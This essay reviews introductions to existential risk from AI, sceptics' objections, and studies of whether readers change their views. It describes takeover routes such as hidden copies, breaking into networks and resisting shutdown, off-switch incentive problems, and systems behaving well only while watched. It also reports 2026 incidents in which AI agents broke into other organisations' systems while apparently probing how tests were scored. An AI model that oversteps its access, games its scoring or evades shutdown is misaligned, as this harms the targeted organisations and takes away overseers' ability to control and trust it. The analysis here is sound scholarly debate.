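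They reduce the older argument, up to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that progress will be sudden and produce a single system able to dominate the world. The second is that almost any goal such a system might have would lead to catastrophe, because so many goals are easier to achieve with more resources and less human interference. The conclusion is that building it will be disastrous unless people are extremely careful.

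The premise about sudden progress is the weakest. A new technology usually has slightly worse predecessors, especially when many people are trying to build it, and AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and found few. Burden and colleagues think the argument survives without this premise, since researchers have described gradual routes to the same outcome. They also think it would be safer to build many narrow AI services, each with a limited task, than one general agent, but that companies will probably build general agents anyway because they will make more money.

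The gradual scenarios, which Burden and colleagues take from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, may involve no villain and no moment of takeover. For example, an AI system that a city uses to reduce reported crime could prevent crimes, but it could also discourage people from reporting them. If other systems had similar targets for company profits or life satisfaction, the official figures might keep improving while people gradually lost influence over what happens. People might survive, but machines would make most of the important decisions. These scenarios are closer to the "boring" catastrophes of Liu and colleagues than to Ord's hidden copies and stolen money.

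Burden and colleagues also discuss the obvious remedy, an off switch, using a 2015 paper by Soares and others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 10 points for finishing its job safely. It gains by preventing a shutdown worth 5 points and by provoking one worth 15. Setting the value at exactly 10 removes both incentives if the safe job is the only option, but it can also make gambling more attractive. Suppose the system could instead take a gamble with an even chance of 20 points or nothing. If the gamble fails, the system can behave so badly that people shut it down, and collect 10 points. The gamble is therefore worth 15 points on average, so the system chooses it over the safe job.

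They also describe a problem that can arise even when the reward is well chosen. Training rewards good behaviour, so a system that has some other goal, but behaves well while its makers are watching, will score the same as one that does the task as intended. Burden and colleagues say it isn't clear how serious this problem will be in practice, but they do report simpler failures that have been observed. Standard algorithms did very poorly when researchers tested them in small simulated worlds designed to reveal faults such as cheating to get a reward.

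### A hazard, or something that makes other hazards worse?

Ord treats AI mainly as a hazard in its own right. He gives only a sentence each to the misuse of powerful systems and a slow slide into a future that AI controls. In his takeover story, one way for an AI to defeat humanity is to have the people under its control use weapons of mass destruction, such as nuclear or biological weapons. If that happened, it would be hard to say whether people had died in a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe.

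Burden and colleagues list several other ways for AI to contribute to existential risk. People might misuse it, or it might leave them less able to think clearly together about other dangers. Better sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons might also weaken nuclear deterrence, and Liu and colleagues gave the same warning about sensors. The title of the volume's final chapter describes military AI as a "contributor" to global catastrophic risk. In their introduction, Beard and colleagues use "risk drivers" for everything in the second half of the book, from natural disasters to AI, which allows for both roles.

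Other disasters can also lead to an AI catastrophe. In one of the gradual scenarios, AI systems run much of the economy and behave well because doing so serves their goals. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few of them to fail, the failures spread, and people find they can no longer remove the rest. A volcanic eruption that would otherwise have been terrible but survivable for humanity might start this process.

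A reader has to accept all six of Ord's steps to accept his hazard. The claim that AI could make a pandemic more likely requires only the belief that AI can give useful technical help to someone who wants to cause one. The history of disease and laboratory accidents is then relevant evidence, and familiar safeguards such as vaccines still work. But this claim usually leads to a less severe conclusion, because such a pandemic would probably leave survivors.

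### What has aged

When Yudkowsky wrote his draft, he could find no major earlier work to cite on the catastrophic risks of AI. He also compared the hope that neural networks would become intelligent through training to alchemy. That looks wrong now, since companies build all the leading systems by training neural networks. But in the same passage he worried that people would build AI by piling up methods that worked, without understanding the whole system. That worry has held up, and seventeen years later Burden and colleagues wrote that developers still did not know what their trained systems were doing.

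Burden and colleagues finished their chapter just before AI systems became much more useful. They described language models as inconsistent at reasoning and generally of little help with practical tasks, which is no longer true. They also reported a forecast of a 50% chance of "transformative" AI by 2055, but in 2026 many people in the field expected it sooner.

Ord wrote that people who worried about AI agreed that AGI was "decades, not years" away, and that they typically wanted research on alignment rather than regulation. He argued that they therefore disagreed less with their critics than it seemed. In September 2026, OpenAI restated its aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and called for mandatory national safety rules. An automated researcher is not necessarily AGI, and the company may miss its date, but people who worry about AI no longer typically expect long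 timelines or oppose regulation. Language models can now describe human values quite well, which Ord might not have expected so soon. But he never thought understanding those values was the main difficulty, since in his account a misaligned system understands that people want something different from what it pursues.

He also wrote that no current AI system could do any of the things in his takeover story. In 2026, developers began to report abilities relevant to the story's early stages, based on their own assessments of their models. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Anthropic said in June that its Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, although it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

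AI agents have also acted outside their authorisation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face case and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. This is good evidence for part of Ord's argument. He had predicted that a system pursuing a reward would do things its makers had not intended, and Burden and colleagues had predicted that it would interfere with the process that produced its score. The case also makes the early stages of the takeover story, such as breaking into other people's computers, much easier to believe.

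The attack is weaker evidence for the rest of Ord's argument. The agents were trying to learn how a test worked, which is a short-term aim, and METR did not conclude that they wanted lasting control over anyone. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents about a week after it ended and moved to contain them, so nobody learned whether they could have held out against people determined to stop them. No case has tested Ord's last escalation, from the power of a criminal gang to power over the world, or Yudkowsky's sudden leap in intelligence.

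## What do AI sceptics object to, and do the introductions answer them?

A sceptic can accept everything METR found about the attack on Hugging Face and still reject Ord's conclusion. Sceptics object to different steps of the argument, and some reject this kind of argument altogether. Most sceptics have made their case in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, so much of the academic work on scepticism comes from people who disagree with them.

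In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected dozens of sceptical claims and sorted them by the mistake they see in each. Two of their section titles include the word "illusion", and Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They restate three popular arguments as premises and conclusions before testing them. But Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development.

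The most developed sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It makes its own objections and supports several of those below.

### "It is too far off to worry about"

In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, replied that nobody knows how to make superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible. Newport, a computer scientist, thinks that larger language models won't be nearly enough and that many key innovations are still missing. AI companies hope their models will find these innovations by programming better versions of themselves. He considers the idea of self-improving AI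 a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

The computer scientist Michael Littman made a more practical objection in 2015. He thought designing specific safeguards for an AI nobody understood yet was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Others compare worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The best reply is that superintelligence may not be distant even if its date is uncertain. Suppose that safety methods need 15 years of research, and that superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of arriving in 20 years. Waiting ten years to see what happens would then carry a one-in-five chance of leaving too little time for that research. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote an answer to the Mars comparison. People are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so neglecting safety is more like planning to move everyone to Mars without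 considering what they will breathe.

Littman could answer that early research may turn out to be about the wrong kind of machine. The introductions partly support him, since Yudkowsky's dismissal of neural networks and part of Ord's account of human values are now out of date. But Burden and colleagues' warning about systems that interfere with their own scores has held up.

Recent events have weakened this objection more than any other. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy found people saying that superintelligence was hundreds or thousands of years away, and that only humans could use language. Littman's version is much weaker now that researchers have capable systems to test safeguards on. Newport's main claim still stands, since nobody has built a superintelligence or shown that AI can improve itself without human help. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their writing, lists an August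 2026 essay in which they argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. They had only two case studies, though, and the "yet" in the title matters because OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

### "AI is a tool and has no goals of its own"

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in 2014 that the danger comes from the actuator, the equipment an algorithm controls, rather than from the algorithm itself, so a program that picks targets is harmless until somebody connects it to a drone. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that choosing the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. An AI clever enough to conquer the world would therefore be clever enough to see that nobody who asks for paperclips wants the planet turned into them.

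Ord replies to Pinker that an AI could understand what people want and still pursue something else. This is plausible, since a fraudster often understands the victim's wishes well. The AI would only need to choose its actions by how well they serve some objective, and it could do that without feelings or desires.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer with the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important, because they think organisations always test technology on small tasks before larger ones. They also expect agents trained to maximise one simple objective over a long period to be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

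The obvious problem is that a system might behave well on the small tasks because it is being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it "a mere engineering problem". They argue that developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on further defences if these methods miss it. Their opponents think a much more capable system would defeat all of these measures. This is the main disagreement between the two sides, and it depends on whether detection methods improve as fast as the systems they check.

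The July 2026 attack weakens the claim that AI systems do only what people tell them to, because nobody told the agents to break into another company. But Lanier could point out that OpenAI had given them the means, and that better isolation would have prevented the attack whatever the agents were pursuing.

AI could cause a catastrophe even if it is only a tool. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by AI Impacts, includes the argument that AI could speed up the discovery of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. It notes that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. It also gives the counterarguments that inventing such a technology doesn't make its use likely, and that technologies bad enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced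 AI.

Some sceptics argue that AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, ignorant or malicious. Since there are already good reasons to address those failings, they see little need to study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They doubt its last step, because it may take research on takeovers to find out which failings matter. For example, someone who hasn't thought about systems that cheat wouldn't see why it is careless to let a system learn how its test is scored.

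They also doubt that every AI catastrophe requires a human failing. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when their results are combined. A sceptic can reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But if every possible cause counts as human frailty, the advice to reduce human frailty becomes too broad to act on.

### "People could stop it"

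Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice if an AI was trying to wipe them out and would turn the computers off. Blake Richards and three co-authors made a fuller argument in the magazine *Noema* (2023). They wrote that a superintelligence would need people for electricity, chips and data centres, much as humans need plants for oxygen, so it would want to preserve humanity. They added that only a fully automated economy would end that dependence, and that people would have many chances to reconsider before they built one.

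Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down.
2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore, people can prevent the catastrophe.

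They dispute the second premise. Most of these checkpoints come after the superintelligence exists, and they think the superintelligence could get past those without anyone's permission. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and keep backup copies of itself. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause terrible damage.

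People could still agree not to build the next system, but they would first have to recognise that it was dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either would happen, because new abilities often surprise developers and no leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. But those companies had not yet seen a serious incident, and they might behave differently after one.

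The sceptic's best answer is that the case against the later checkpoints relies heavily on a definition. Swoboda and colleagues define superintelligence as greatly exceeding humans in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning, so its winning is hardly surprising. Whether any real system could do these things is a separate question. *Monday AI Radar 19*, a newsletter on LessWrong, quotes a critic on this point: "Intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence." The newsletter replies that a misaligned superintelligence could not destroy humanity instantly but would find a way in time. Neither side has evidence, because no such system exists to observe.

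Even if the second premise is true, the conclusion is only that people *can* prevent the catastrophe, not that they will. European governments could have prevented the First World War at several points in the summer of 1914, but they did not.

Recent events only partly support this objection. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents and contained them, as Schmidt would have expected, but only about a week after the attack was over. Schmidt had changed his mind by 2023, when he described AI as an existential risk, though he was worried about malicious people rather than a superintelligence.

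### "Talk of extinction distracts from real harms"

The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has asked why anyone should trust people who invest heavily in AI, praise its potential and then warn that it could end the world. A *Nature* editorial in 2023 argued that such warnings encourage countries to race for AI and let a few technology executives dominate the debate. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as biased systems, misinformation and the loss of privacy. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil argues that people who are charged more for insurance or kept in prison longer because of an algorithm are experiencing "old fashioned power", and that futurists are free to overlook it.

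Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. They cite the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics and funding for its organisations had grown or held steady as such talk increased. In 2024, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, which they think owes more to the popularity of ChatGPT than to fear of extinction. They also note that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products.

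This reply is good but incomplete. It shows that attention to present harms did not fall, but that attention might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about biased systems might want companies to clean up their training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover might think that would do nothing to prevent one.

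Such evidence can't settle another part of the objection, which is about who gets to decide what counts as the problem. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay from autumn 2026, complains that when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, journalists assumed that the people making the technology must know best. The essay quotes the linguist Emily Bender on how the news treats people in the industry as experts and puts critics in a "sceptics box". Bender's complaint is about whom people listen to, so it would still be fair if a believer replied that a warning may be true even when it flatters the person giving it. The events of 2026 have probably strengthened her complaint, since company employees set off much of that year's debate.

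Other critics object that worrying about AI means losing its benefits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI is much more likely to help with existential threats than to cause one, for instance by designing a universal vaccine or protecting against asteroids. Ord's estimates allow a rough check. For everything except AI, they add up to about 9% a century, or 0.9% a decade. If advanced AI removed all of that risk as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would add about 0.9 percentage points of risk, and would be worthwhile if it cut Ord's 10% for AI by about a tenth. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.1%, the same delay could not be worthwhile on these assumptions, because it would add about nine times as much risk as it could remove. The strength of this objection therefore depends almost entirely on how likely an AI catastrophe is without a delay.

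### "A long argument is not evidence"

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) attacks Bostrom's book of that name. It opens with the physicists who checked, before the first atomic test in 1945, whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. Bostrom's argument needs a list of premises about minds, for which nobody has comparable laws. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warns in general against arguments that give a future technology magical powers, because such arguments can't be refuted.

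The argument's length also matters, because a reader who finds every step fairly plausible can easily overlook how much the probability falls with each added step. If each of Ord's six steps had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 26% chance. At 50% each, it would have under 2%.

There are two good replies. One is that the steps are not independent. An AI that far surpasses humans and is resisting correction is much more likely to succeed than AI in general, so the later steps may deserve high probabilities. The other is that there may be several routes to the same outcome. Burden and colleagues dropped the premise about sudden progress and still found gradual ways for people to lose control.

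Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also give a much worse reply. They suggest that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs the sceptics' doubts. They admit in a footnote that this argument may be weak and that it resembles Pascal's Wager, which holds that a small chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. This kind of reasoning makes people like Cegłowski suspicious, since it would justify almost any precaution against almost anything.

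Narayanan and Kapoor make the methodological objection more precise by calling a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled whether it would. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because nobody doubts that it could happen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative AI risk they discuss.

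The asteroid is an awkward example for a sceptic, because astronomers took the 2% seriously and kept measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor would support a similar response to AI, since they want more funding for research on its risks. They object to restricting the technology while the question is open. In their view, a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Experiments on AI systems couldn't refute this view, because it is about political legitimacy. A believer might answer that governments often restrict dangerous activities before the evidence is complete, and that waiting is also risky if the first clear proof would be the catastrophe.

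Events have done little to answer this objection. Experiments and accidents now provide some evidence for the middle steps of Ord's argument, which in 2020 rested almost entirely on reasoning, as the last steps still do. Researchers have also begun to study the method itself. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), for example, reviews the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI.

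### "Society will have time to adapt"

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean that they expect it to change the world over decades, much as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products, and think each has its own speed limit.

The main example of slow adoption is electricity, which barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and change how people worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. AlphaZero mastered its games in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, because their mistakes can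 kill people. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the comparison between humans and other species that Ord and Yudkowsky rely on. They argue that the important thing is power over the environment, which humans have because of their technology. People with AI tools will become more capable too, so AI systems on their own will not leave them far behind. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want safety work to stop capable systems from acquiring power, using audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-offs, all of which engineers already use elsewhere.

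Their view affects policy. If superintelligence is coming, it makes sense to keep powerful AI in a few hands that governments can watch. If AI is normal technology, they think that would make things worse, because everyone would depend on the same few models and a flaw in one could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the systems an attacker or a faulty AI would have to get through. Some of these measures, such as better cybersecurity and protection for whistleblowers, would help in either case. Others, such as releasing powerful models openly, would make a superintelligence harder to control if their view turned out to be wrong.

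The strongest reply is that an AI system can be dangerous before factories and hospitals adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so slow adoption offered no protection. Malicious users can also adopt AI faster than hospitals because they have no regulator to satisfy. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders have AI too and that good security limits the damage. That may be true of most attacks, but it is a separate argument from slow adoption.

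They also leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and its dynamics are different. This is a large omission, since governments at war have often adopted new weapons quickly. *The Era of Global Risk* does cover military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two falsifiable predictions. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not refute the second prediction, because people often give to charity willingly. A proper test would have to involve persuading people to do something bad for them, which few ethics committees would allow.

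The forecast has held up fairly well so far for the economy as a whole. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Mounk that he still expected the big changes to take decades. Mounk recalled a well-known Silicon Valley figure telling him in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field within eighteen months. Bigger changes might still come later, and the forecast was not mainly about what happens inside AI companies.

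In the same interview, Narayanan said "we're not AI skeptics". He and Kapoor refuse to give probabilities, so it is unclear whether they consider extinction by AI very unlikely. Their critics disagree about what is wrong with the essay. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor seem to expect gradual progress to something like AGI, which would hardly be normal. *AI is not normal technology*, on LessWrong, suggests the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) also rejects the label, although Watters criticises AI in education rather than warning about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is much middle ground, and explain why in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which compares their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very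 rapid progress.

### Which introductions answer which objections?

Only three of the introductions discuss the case for AI risk at any length, so the table covers those.

| Objection | *The Precipice*, 2020 | 2008 volume | *The Era of Global Risk*, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too far off | Yes, using a survey of researchers | Partly; warns that the change could be sudden | Briefly, using a forecast |
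| A tool without goals | Yes, through reward-seeking | Partly; warns against assuming human motives | Most fully; compares agents with narrow services |
| People could stop it | Yes, through copies and deception | Partly; "intelligence is no match for a gun" | Most fully; analyses the off switch |
| Distraction | Names present harms, then moves on | No | Indirectly, in chapters on justice and inclusion |
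| Long arguments | Admits the case is speculative | Gives doubts their own chapter | Weighs the premises and drops one |
| Time to adapt | No | No | Partly, through gradual loss of control |

Leslie, Rees, Posner, and Sundaram and Mani say too little about AI to answer these objections. The student slides list "unaligned AI" without arguing for it, so a sceptical student would have to take Ord's 10% estimate on trust or ignore it.

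The introductions best cover objections to a particular step in the argument, such as the claim that people could switch a dangerous system off. Burden and colleagues also set out the weaknesses in the older arguments, which should make their account more convincing to a doubtful reader, but it comes near the end of an academic volume that few such readers will pick up. Ord reaches far more people and takes the objections about goals and control seriously. He honestly admits that the case is speculative, but this leaves open how a speculative case can support an estimate as high as 10%.

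Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out after all three books, so none of them could answer it directly. The gradual scenarios in *The Era of Global Risk* come closest to an answer, because people adopt AI slowly and sensibly and still lose control. But they do little to rebut the essay's claim that institutions will keep adjusting as the technology spreads.

The chapter "Democratising Risk" in the 2024 anthology is the most sympathetic to readers who think talk of extinction serves the powerful. But it criticises how researchers study catastrophe in general, and leaves open whether AI could cause one.

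## Do general readers change their views?

Ord answers many of the sceptics' objections, as do Burden and colleagues, but a reader can understand a good answer without changing their mind. Since 2016, researchers, bloggers and campaigners have tested whether people's views change after they read, watch or hear something about AI risk. On average, people usually became a little more worried, but many of the tests had faults that could have produced part of the increase.

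### How do researchers measure a change of mind?

The simplest method is to ask people the same question before and after they read something. Suppose a group's average estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity is 10% before they read an article and 16% afterwards. The article may have caused the increase of 6 percentage points, but there are other possible explanations. Some people had probably never thought about the question, and might have given a different answer five minutes later without reading anything. Others might guess that the researcher hopes for a higher number and give one (a demand effect). People who first answered 0% can't lower their estimate, so any change in their answers raises the average.

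A control condition helps with most of these problems. Researchers randomly assign people to read either the article or something unrelated, and ask both groups the same questions. If estimates rise by 6 points among the article's readers and by 4 in the control group, the article probably added about 2. Demand effects can remain, because people who have just read about AI and extinction can guess the study's purpose more easily than the control group can. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking only half the participants for an estimate before they read, so that the rest have no earlier answer to adjust.

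Researchers also need to survey readers again weeks later, since opinions can drift back. If the people who skip the follow-up differ from those who complete it, the effect can look more or less durable than it is.

### Four essays and a placebo

The blogger Scott Alexander ran an early and fairly careful test on more than 3,000 of his readers, described in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). He assigned each reader one of five essays based on the last digit of their date of birth. Four argued that AI is dangerous. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether people live in a computer simulation, and served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers felt fairly sure who had written theirs. About 70% said they had finished the essay.

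He decided in advance that the main question would be how concerned people were about AI risk, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rose by 0.5 points, a small change equivalent to half the readers going up by one point and the rest not changing. The four essays did significantly better than the placebo, but did not differ significantly from one another.

Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument, again on a ten-point scale:

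| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within a year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

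Readers most doubted that human-level AI would arrive this century and that it would then improve very quickly. They were more willing to believe that a hostile superintelligence would win. The essays concentrated on different steps of the argument, but there was little sign that any of them moved readers more on its own step than the others did. Alexander suggested that people who became more worried in general might have raised all their answers a little. If so, they were revising an overall impression rather than judging each step separately.

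People can also believe in a risk without being very concerned about it. One commenter found four people in the data who gave the top score to the claims that human-level AI would arrive within a century, that it would be hostile and that it would win, but who rated their own concern at 1 or 2. They may have thought that nothing could be done, or that other people were already working on it.

A month later, average concern had fallen back by about 0.2 points. Alexander estimated that about two-thirds of the effect remained, and all four essay groups were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. But only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second, a dropout rate of about 35%. Dropout can't explain the original rise, which Alexander measured on the first day. It could have distorted the follow-up, for instance if people who lost interest in AI risk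 also lost interest in the survey.

Another commenter thought readers might have raised their answers out of politeness towards a writer they liked. Alexander had tried to prevent this by giving only half of them the first set of questions, and both halves changed in the same way. So readers were probably not just raising a number they remembered, though someone without an earlier answer could still pick a polite one. The commenter asked whether the result would hold if "someone less beloved" ran the experiment, which is a fair question about any study of a blogger's own followers.

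### What can a test without a control show?

*Paper Summary* (2023), a forum post from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of these risks, describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis. She ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. Every group answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about the dangers of AI. The material included a video of Elon Musk, a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

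On average, people's estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Georgiadis also asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. She counted people as more aware if they added AI to the list afterwards or moved it higher. The share who did so ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item, and averaged 40%.

These shares are hard to interpret without a control group, partly because they count only people who moved in one direction. Suppose an article has no effect, but when people answer a question a second time, a fifth happen to give a higher answer and a fifth a lower one. A researcher who counts only the increases will report that the article persuaded 20% of its readers. Georgiadis's scoring grouped people who moved AI down the list with people who left it where it was.

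The list question may also overstate how many people changed their minds. According to a comment by one of the people behind the research, more than 90% of participants did not mention AI in their first list. They then spent several minutes on an article about AI causing extinction, so most of them probably had AI in mind when they made the second list. Some had probably changed their minds, but others may simply have remembered what they had just read.

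The rise in the average estimate is better evidence, because people who lowered their estimates pull the average down. The rise could still include demand effects, and Georgiadis did not check whether it lasted. The post suggests, citing earlier research, that about half of such changes tend to persist.

Comparisons between her groups are a little more reliable, since demand effects probably influenced all of them. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. Women moved 4.3 points more than men, and people with a bachelor's degree 3 points more than people with other levels of education. But the videos were about Musk and Hawking, so the famous names may have mattered as much as the format.

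In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts, then asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. He did not ask about their concern beforehand. The whole survey took them three minutes on average, and 79% said they were more concerned. He concluded that public concern is highly "tractable", meaning easy to influence.

Wilson's result doesn't support that conclusion. Readers could answer that they were less concerned, unchanged, slightly more concerned, moderately more concerned or much more concerned, so three of the five answers reported a rise and only one reported a fall. People are also poor judges of how much a text has changed them, and many would find it rude to say that it hadn't. Twenty of the 100 readers were Wilson's friends and family. He called the study a pilot, and it may be useful for choosing texts to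 test properly.

### Why did the Harvard median rise by 20 points and the mean by 6?

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave the Harvard talk mentioned earlier. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, and had just written a book on the subject with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

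In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares describe an event that about 180 people attended, 89 of whom completed surveys both before and after. The respondents' median estimate of the risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more because people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median could therefore only be one of seven numbers, and after 50% the next one is 70%.

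The mean gives a much better idea than the median of how answers changed at Harvard, because the median can jump when only one person changes their answer. Suppose five people answer 30%, 50%, 50%, 70% and 70%, so the median is 50% and the mean is 54%. If one of the people at 50% moves up a single range, to 70%, the median rises 20 points to 70%, while the mean rises to 58%. At Harvard, 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer before and after, 29 went up and 6 went down.

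Kestin and Soares calculate that a split of 29 rises to 6 falls is 3,734 times as likely if most people who change their answer go up as it is if rises and falls are equally common. The rise was therefore almost certainly not due to chance, but it could reflect demand effects as well as persuasion, since both would push answers upwards. The survey's anonymity probably reduced demand effects, but people answered straight after hearing the speaker's case. The speaker was also one of the two people who analysed the results.

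The audience was unusual as well. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. That figure had little room to rise and was 96% after the event, although the share who agreed strongly went from 73% to 85%. People also became slightly more confident in their estimates, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

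### What happens when people see counterarguments?

AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). Each person estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of ten short arguments for AI risk, or a dummy argument, rated how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again. The first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, more than double the 5% median among AI researchers.

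In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. This was confusing, because many who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

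The fall in the small first round is harder to put down to luck than the rise in the main round. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as the first round's 21 to 7 would happen about one time in 80, and one at least as uneven as the main round's, roughly 100 to 75, about one time in 15. So the evidence that the arguments raised estimates at all is fairly weak. AI Impacts did not assign people at random to see counterarguments. Those who saw them and those who didn't took part in different rounds, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

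The dummy argument makes the rise look weaker still. It was introduced in the same way as the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but readers were told only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It came third from bottom of the eleven for raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments, and third from top for how compelling people found it. Some people may reasonably have meant that the point about music was convincing, in which case their ratings of how compelling it was don't measure whether they became more worried about AI. With only about 45 people per argument, the exact order doesn't mean much.

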